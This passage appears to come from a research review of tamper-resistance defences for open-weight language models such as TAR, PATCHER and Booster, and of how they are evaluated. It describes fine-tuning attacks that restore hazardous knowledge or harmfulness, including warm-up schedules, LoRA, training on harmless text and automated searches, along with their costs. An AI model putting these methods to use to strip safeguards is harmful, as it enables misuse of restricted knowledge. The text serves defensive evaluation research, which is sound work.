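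Their adaptation of SOPHON never produced a usable model despite extensive tuning. After the biosecurity attacks, it answered only 28.3% of hazardous questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for TAR. But its general accuracy was 27.2% before any attack, barely better than guessing, so the low hazardous score is not evidence that the safeguard worked.

Defenders also have to tune the loss weights separately for each task. The weight on TAR's tamper-resistance loss is 4.0 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, 3.0 for chemical security and 0.1 for refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the refusal model with 100 defense updates, then fine-tuned it for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to improve its general ability.

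*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* says that TAR, Booster and Vaccine (which trains a model to tolerate small shifts in its internal activations) need careful tuning for each model size to avoid instability, and presents PATCHER as easier to tune. The paper doesn't test whether each method's settings still work when moved from one model to another, so the claim rests mainly on the experimenters' experience.

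If the claim is right, tuning could easily take more compute than the final training run. The paper tried four step lengths and four penalty weights for Booster, which makes 16 combinations. Running all of them in full, at 3.32 hours each, would take about 53 hours, and a developer might have to repeat the search for every new model size. Searching over the adversary distribution as well would multiply the total again.

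### What TAR gives up in usefulness

TAR's knowledge safeguards reduce general accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The table shows accuracy on MMLU subjects outside the restricted area, before any attack.

| Restricted subject | Undefended model (%) | TAR (%) | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 54.7 | 12.6 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 56.5 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 7.5 |

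Since guessing scores 25%, the biosecurity model keeps only about 70% of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. Training used six configurations for each subject, so the number of configurations can't explain the differences between subjects. The data differed, and chemical security also had a different loss weight.

The initial safeguard alone accounts for 7.6 of the 12.6 points the biosecurity model loses, so simulated attacks did not cause the whole drop. The next table compares the model with only the initial safeguard to TAR at two weights on the tamper-resistance loss, with the weight on the retain loss fixed at 1.

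| Biosecurity model | General accuracy before attack (%) | WMDP accuracy after attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| TAR, weight 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| TAR, weight 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

With a weight of 1, training against attacks lowers post-attack accuracy by 21.7 points while general accuracy rises by 2.8. The retain loss probably explains the rise, since it can repair some of the damage from the initial safeguard. Raising the weight to 4 lowers post-attack accuracy by only another 4.7 points and costs 7.8 points of general accuracy. (Tamirisa and colleagues describe this improvement as nearly 10%, which fits neither the 4.7-point drop nor the relative reduction of 12%.)

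Most of the measured resistance therefore came without any loss of general accuracy compared with the initial safeguard, but the last part came with a large loss. A developer who cares about ordinary users might well prefer the smaller weight. These results cover only one subject and two weights, so a different weight could be the best compromise.

TAR can also make the model less useful to people who fine-tune it for honest purposes. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that these users must keep text resembling the restricted data out of their training sets, or the model may perform poorly. For biosecurity, the restricted data include ordinary cell biology, so this limit could affect biologists with no interest in weapons. Simulating attacks with a wider range of data might protect the model against more adversaries but also make it perform poorly for more honest users.

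Fine-tuning on unrelated subjects seems to work normally. Training on economics text raised the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, and the chemical-security model's from 58.6% to 62.8%. Two of the six attacks simulated for the chemical-security model used only harmless text, but this didn't prevent it from learning a new subject.

PATCHER's MMLU scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they can't be compared with the 10.6 points that TAR loses before anyone fine-tunes it. When the harmless part of the fine-tuning data came from Alpaca, PATCHER scored 41.9%, compared with 35.7% for plain safety training. With Code-Alpaca, the scores were 29.8% and 26.0%. Booster scored below 15% in both cases, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer.

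### Separating the attacks from the loss weight

None of these experiments shows how much training against a more diverse set of attacks reduces general accuracy. The comparison of TAR's two loss weights changes how strongly training responds to attacks but keeps the attacks the same. Adding the mixed-order attack changed the set, but Tamirisa and colleagues report no general accuracy for the model trained without it. For their comparison of attack lengths, they report only losses during a test attack. PATCHER's comparisons of attack length and reuse period don't include accuracy on ordinary tasks.

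Comparing a narrow and a wide set of attacks at the same loss weight wouldn't fully show whether variety itself reduces general accuracy. Harsher attacks usually leave a larger tamper-resistance loss, which can produce larger gradients. If the average tamper-resistance gradient doubled in size, it would grow relative to the retain gradient just as if the defender had doubled the loss weight. The model might then lose general accuracy because of the larger gradient, even if variety did no harm.

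A better test would train models against each set of attacks at several loss weights and plot general accuracy against post-attack accuracy. If the wide set gave lower general accuracy at the same level of resistance, the extra variety would be making the model less useful. If the two curves coincided, the defender could get the same trade-off from either set by adjusting the loss weight. With two sets, four weights and TAR's usual 48,000 attack steps per run, the test would take 384,000 attack steps, not counting repeat runs to measure chance variation.

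## Testing against attacks that were not simulated

To find out whether the simulated attacks were broad enough, a defender has to attack the finished model in ways that training left out. A held-out attack is a test attack whose configuration did not appear in training. Changing any one setting makes a new configuration, so this standard is easy to meet. All 26 of TAR's biosecurity tests meet it by length alone, since they last 500 steps and the simulated attacks last 64.

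### What TAR's 26 tests cover

The table sorts the tests by what separates them from the simulated attacks, apart from their length.

| Difference from the simulated attacks | Number of tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 |
| At most, the order of harmless and hazardous text | 2 |
| Harmless text only | 2 |
| Hazardous text from an unseen collection | 2 |
| Another optimizer | 6 |
| Lower learning rate, once with warm-up | 2 |
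| Warm-up, or repeated decay and restart | 4 |
| Another batch size | 4 |
| LoRA | 2 |

Of the 26 attacks, 24 are full-parameter, 20 use standard AdamW, and only two use the wholly unseen hazardous text. Nearly all the attacks come in pairs, with one using twice the learning rate of the other. If the two attacks in a pair always succeed or fail together, the 26 attacks provide about as much information as 13. Similarity between the pairs reduces that information further.

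How much each weakness affects the average also depends on the mix of tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that LoRA fine-tuning gets past TAR and point out that TAR's own results had already shown this. Yet if both LoRA tests had restored accuracy to the undefended model's 70.5%, they would have raised the average over all 26 tests by only about 3 percentage points. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more for security than the average does.

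### TAR's first release

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in August 2024 and reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In December, Qi and colleagues published reruns of three of the TAR paper's attacks against a biosecurity model that TAR's developers had released. Each attack fine-tunes every weight for 1,000 steps on the cell-biology passages, using AdamW at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The attacks differ only in batch size and warm-up. Qi and colleagues used the developers' code and ran each attack with five different random seeds.

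The TAR paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. All three figures fell within the range of the five reruns, so the reruns don't contradict the original measurements. But the best run of every attack reached more than 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy, so an attacker whose first attempt failed might have succeeded by trying again.

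Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fault in their data loading. A Hugging Face component replaced their chosen random seeds with a default seed, so the batch orders in the tests were a subset of those in training. Because batch order is part of an attack's configuration, the test attacks were less new than they seemed. A test attack at a learning rate used in training could begin with much the same sequence of batches that the model had learned to resist.

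After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack with five different batch orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in all five runs, and then the runs diverged. They report resistance up to 500 steps across several batch orders for nearly all their test attacks. In the revised paper, they claim resistance for hundreds of steps instead of thousands, and they average results over three seeds for each attack.

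This reply accounts for the 1,000-step reruns, but an attacker can easily train for 1,000 steps instead of 500. Averaging over seeds can also hide a successful attack. Three runs that end at 28%, 28% and 65% average about 40%, but the attacker needs only the 65% run.

### Why a slower start defeated TAR

Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR fail. In the failed runs, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspected that these large updates were damaging the model badly, so they designed an attack whose learning rate warmed up over 100 steps and then gradually fell. With this attack, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

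TAR's test set included warm-up, but only over 30 steps, and the results of this version varied widely in the reruns. A test set can therefore include a type of attack but omit the version that works.

Qi and colleagues also recovered much of the restricted knowledge with the same schedule when they fine-tuned only on the harmless biology text that TAR uses to preserve general ability. TAR's tests had used this text with a constant learning rate and hazardous text with warm-up, but never harmless text with warm-up. Qi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge had remained in the model, since harmless text should not teach it. They are probably right, although the text was sorted only by whether a passage concerns cells, so it may contain some relevant facts.

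Even a complete list of settings may not fully define an attack. When Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with Hugging Face's standard training program instead of the developers' code, the attacks generally became more stable and more successful.

Their tests also revealed problems with the measurements themselves. TAR's first released biosecurity model scored about 25% on WMDP in the usual format, but more than 45% when they put each question in Llama-3's chat format and extracted the answer from the model's full reply. Nobody had attacked the model at this point. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the data meant to preserve general ability contained a lot of the restricted biology, and they released a second model without this weakness. (Qi and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attacks on the second model.)

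That correction seems to have made the model worse at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the perplexity of the answers using another language model, GPT-2. Higher perplexity means that GPT-2 assigned the text a lower probability. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second, which often wrote nonsense.

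General multiple-choice accuracy was a poor indicator of such problems, because a model can still choose between four options when it can no longer write out a solution. The second TAR model scored 55.0% on MMLU, compared with 65.7% for the undefended model, but 4.8% on GSM8K maths problems, compared with 74.4%.

RepNoise, which doesn't simulate fine-tuning attacks, failed in a similar way. Its original tests disabled data shuffling. With shuffling on, the defended model became almost as harmful as the undefended one in the worst of five runs at each of the two higher learning rates. Narrow tests are therefore a problem for tamper resistance in general, not only for methods that simulate attacks.

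### Attacks tuned to each model

Qi and colleagues designed their stronger attack after studying TAR. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues instead relied on an automatic search, which comes to 7,560 attacks at 40 trials for each of 21 models and nine kinds of attack. Eight kinds of attack fine-tune the model:

- full-parameter and LoRA training on harmless data;
- full-parameter and LoRA training on harmful data;
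- training on harmful data in other languages;
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning.

The ninth leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

The most effective form of jailbreak-tuning had an average harmfulness score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 for full-parameter attacks and 0.81 for LoRA, so an attacker hardly needs a specialized method.

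Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. Most of the defenses did little to reduce harmfulness. One of the better ones, CRL, trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless text. It lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it didn't help against malicious attacks, after which the CRL model and the undefended model both scored 0.85.

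TamperBench counts only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than a tenth of its original value, and this limit may have exaggerated TAR's advantage over the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues measured accuracy on 560 questions. The TAR model was less accurate to begin with, so an attack was excluded if the model lost more than about 10 correct answers, compared with about 25 for the undefended model. Random variation of 10 answers is common with 560 questions, so chance may have excluded some strong attacks on TAR.

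Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses, including TAR and Booster, with the settings from the original papers. They applied each one to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then repeated the searches.

| Defense | Result under malicious attacks |
| --- | --- |
| TAR | Average harmfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
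| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models fell to 7–9% before any attack, yet average harmfulness was still at least 0.70 |

The search makes these results much more informative about determined attackers than a fixed list of attacks would. The results do not isolate the effect of the adversary distribution, because the defenses also differ in their losses and data.

### Attacks that continue for longer

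An attacker can also train for longer without changing any other setting. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses against longer training: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, SDD, Booster and CTRAP. Of these, only Booster and CTRAP simulate harmful fine-tuning.

Each LoRA attack trained for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps) at a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$. All 72 attacks on defended models increased harmfulness.

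Some attacks increased harmfulness without reducing the model's general accuracy. When Llama-2-7B defended with Vaccine was attacked at the highest learning rate, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general accuracy rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. In most of the 72 attacks, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defenses did little even to delay the attack.

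Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defenses erode because each was designed for a limited attacker. SAM-unlearning, like VAA, trains the model under small weight changes. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with unrelated text, so that later training on harmful answers should damage its general ability. Nothing maintains these properties once the weights are public, and with enough training an attacker moves the weights out of the region where the properties hold.

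This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't measure how far the weights moved or whether harmfulness began to rise where the protection ended. A direct check for Booster would compare how far the weights had moved when harmfulness began to rise with the length of its simulated step.

The attacks also can't show how few steps an attacker needs. The learning rate rises over the first 337 steps and then falls until step 3,375. An attacker with only 300 steps would fit the whole schedule into them, and might do more harm than the 3,375-step attack had done by step 300. Every attack also used one seed and the same order of examples on each pass. Given the experience with TAR, this is a reason to treat small differences between defenses with caution.

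### How fair PATCHER's comparison is to TAR

A test can also mislead when experimenters scale down the training of a competing defense. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, TAR did worse than plain safety training, but the experimenters had retrained TAR with a shortened recipe. The table compares how much harmful data the simulated attacks process under each recipe.

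| TAR recipe | Defense updates | Steps per attack | Batch size | Examples processed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, hazardous knowledge | 750 | 64 | 64 | 3,072,000 |
| Original, refusal | 100 | 64 | 64 | 409,600 |
| PATCHER comparison | 250 | 64 | 4 | 64,000 |

This comparison is about refusal. The retrained version made more defense updates than the original refusal recipe, but its simulated attacks processed only about a sixth as many examples. Its smaller batches also made the gradient noise about four times as large. Noisy steps partly cancel each other out, so the simulated attacks may have been weaker.

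The smaller batches are defensible because PATCHER's simulated attacks and the standard test attack also use batches of 4, which keeps the batch size the same for both methods. But TAR's developers tuned their method under different conditions.

TAR's poor scores in this comparison are therefore weak evidence about its choice of simulated attacks. That choice could be the cause, but so could the smaller batches or a loss weight that doesn't suit the new model. Hossain and colleagues' version, which used the original settings, is a fairer test of the method, and it helped slightly on one of three models. Isolating the effect of the simulated attacks would require training TAR fully on the new model and changing only those attacks.

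### Whether a defender can patch every gap

Tamirisa and colleagues expect that defenders can close the remaining gaps by adding the missing attacks to training, as they did with the mixed-order adversary. Zloczower and colleagues stress that the attacker chooses an attack after seeing the released weights.

The two views predict different results when a defender patches a model repeatedly. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the configurations an attacker has the resources to run defeats the safeguard. A random search then needs $1/q$ trials on average, or five if $q$ is 20%. If patching works, simulating each successful attack lowers $q$ for the whole range of attacks. If each round halved $q$ from 20%, the attacker would need an average of 80 trials after four rounds. If the attacker keeps the advantage, the patched model will resist the attacks the defender added to training, but a new search designed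 around that model will succeed about as quickly as before.

If patching works, the worst score should fall along with the average, even on kinds of attack that the defender never added. If patches only cover known attacks, the average will fall as more of the test attacks become known, but the worst score will stay high.

The evidence so far favours the attacker but does not settle the question. TAR went through one documented round of patching, and Qi and colleagues then broke the patched version with a different schedule. But nobody in these studies added that schedule to TAR's training and searched again for an attack that works. Qi and colleagues also cite research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. After a decade of work in that field, slight changes to an attack still regularly defeat published defences.

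Searching is also cheap, at least for small models. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* probably cost about $200, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At 2 cents a step, 40 attacks of 1,000 steps would cost about $800. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size, so these figures may be a poor guide to the cost for much larger models.

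### A sound test protocol

Testing requires a definite claim. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a model resists any full-parameter or LoRA fine-tuning of up to 1,000 steps. The tests would then have to cover that whole range.

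To test whether resistance carries over to attacks that were not simulated, the defender should hold out whole types of attack, not just individual configurations. For example, the defender could train against full-parameter attacks only and keep all LoRA attacks for the test. The result would still depend on which type was held out, so a defender with five types of attack could train five models, leaving a different type out of each model's training.

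The developers also need to avoid using the test attacks to make design decisions. Training against attacks that broke earlier versions, as TAR's developers did, is a good way to improve a defense. But those attacks have then shaped the defense, so the final test needs different ones, preferably chosen by people outside the project.

For each reserved type, the attacker should tune the settings against the finished model while keeping its loss of usefulness within a set limit. The attacker should also run a search of the same size on an undefended model for comparison. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the attacker's success. If 40 equally good attacks each have a measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best one will appear about 4 points better than it is. The tester should therefore rerun the winning settings with new seeds and new test questions.

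Five seeds are enough to expose an attack that often works, but not to rule one out. An attack that succeeds 45% of the time has a 5% chance of failing on all five seeds. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below 10%, a tester would need 29 runs that all fail. Reports should give the number of successful runs as well as the mean.

Testers need to check attack length separately. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule from research on adversarial examples that testers should plot the attack's success against the number of steps and confirm that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing tamper resistance, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, and combines the results into a single score. But to find the shortest successful attack, the tester has to run separate attacks with schedules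 suited to each length.

Some attacks involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because users can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. A developer who claims only resistance to fine-tuning can leave these attacks out of the test, but one who makes a broader claim about misuse has to include them.

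The results should show the worst score for each type of attack beside the average, along with the undefended model's scores. Averaging within each type before averaging across types stops twenty similar tests from outweighing two LoRA attacks. With five reserved types, 40 trials each and 1,000 steps per trial, the searches take 200,000 attack steps, about four times as many as TAR's entire biosecurity training. At the forum post's estimate of 2 cents a step, they would cost about $4,000 for a small model.
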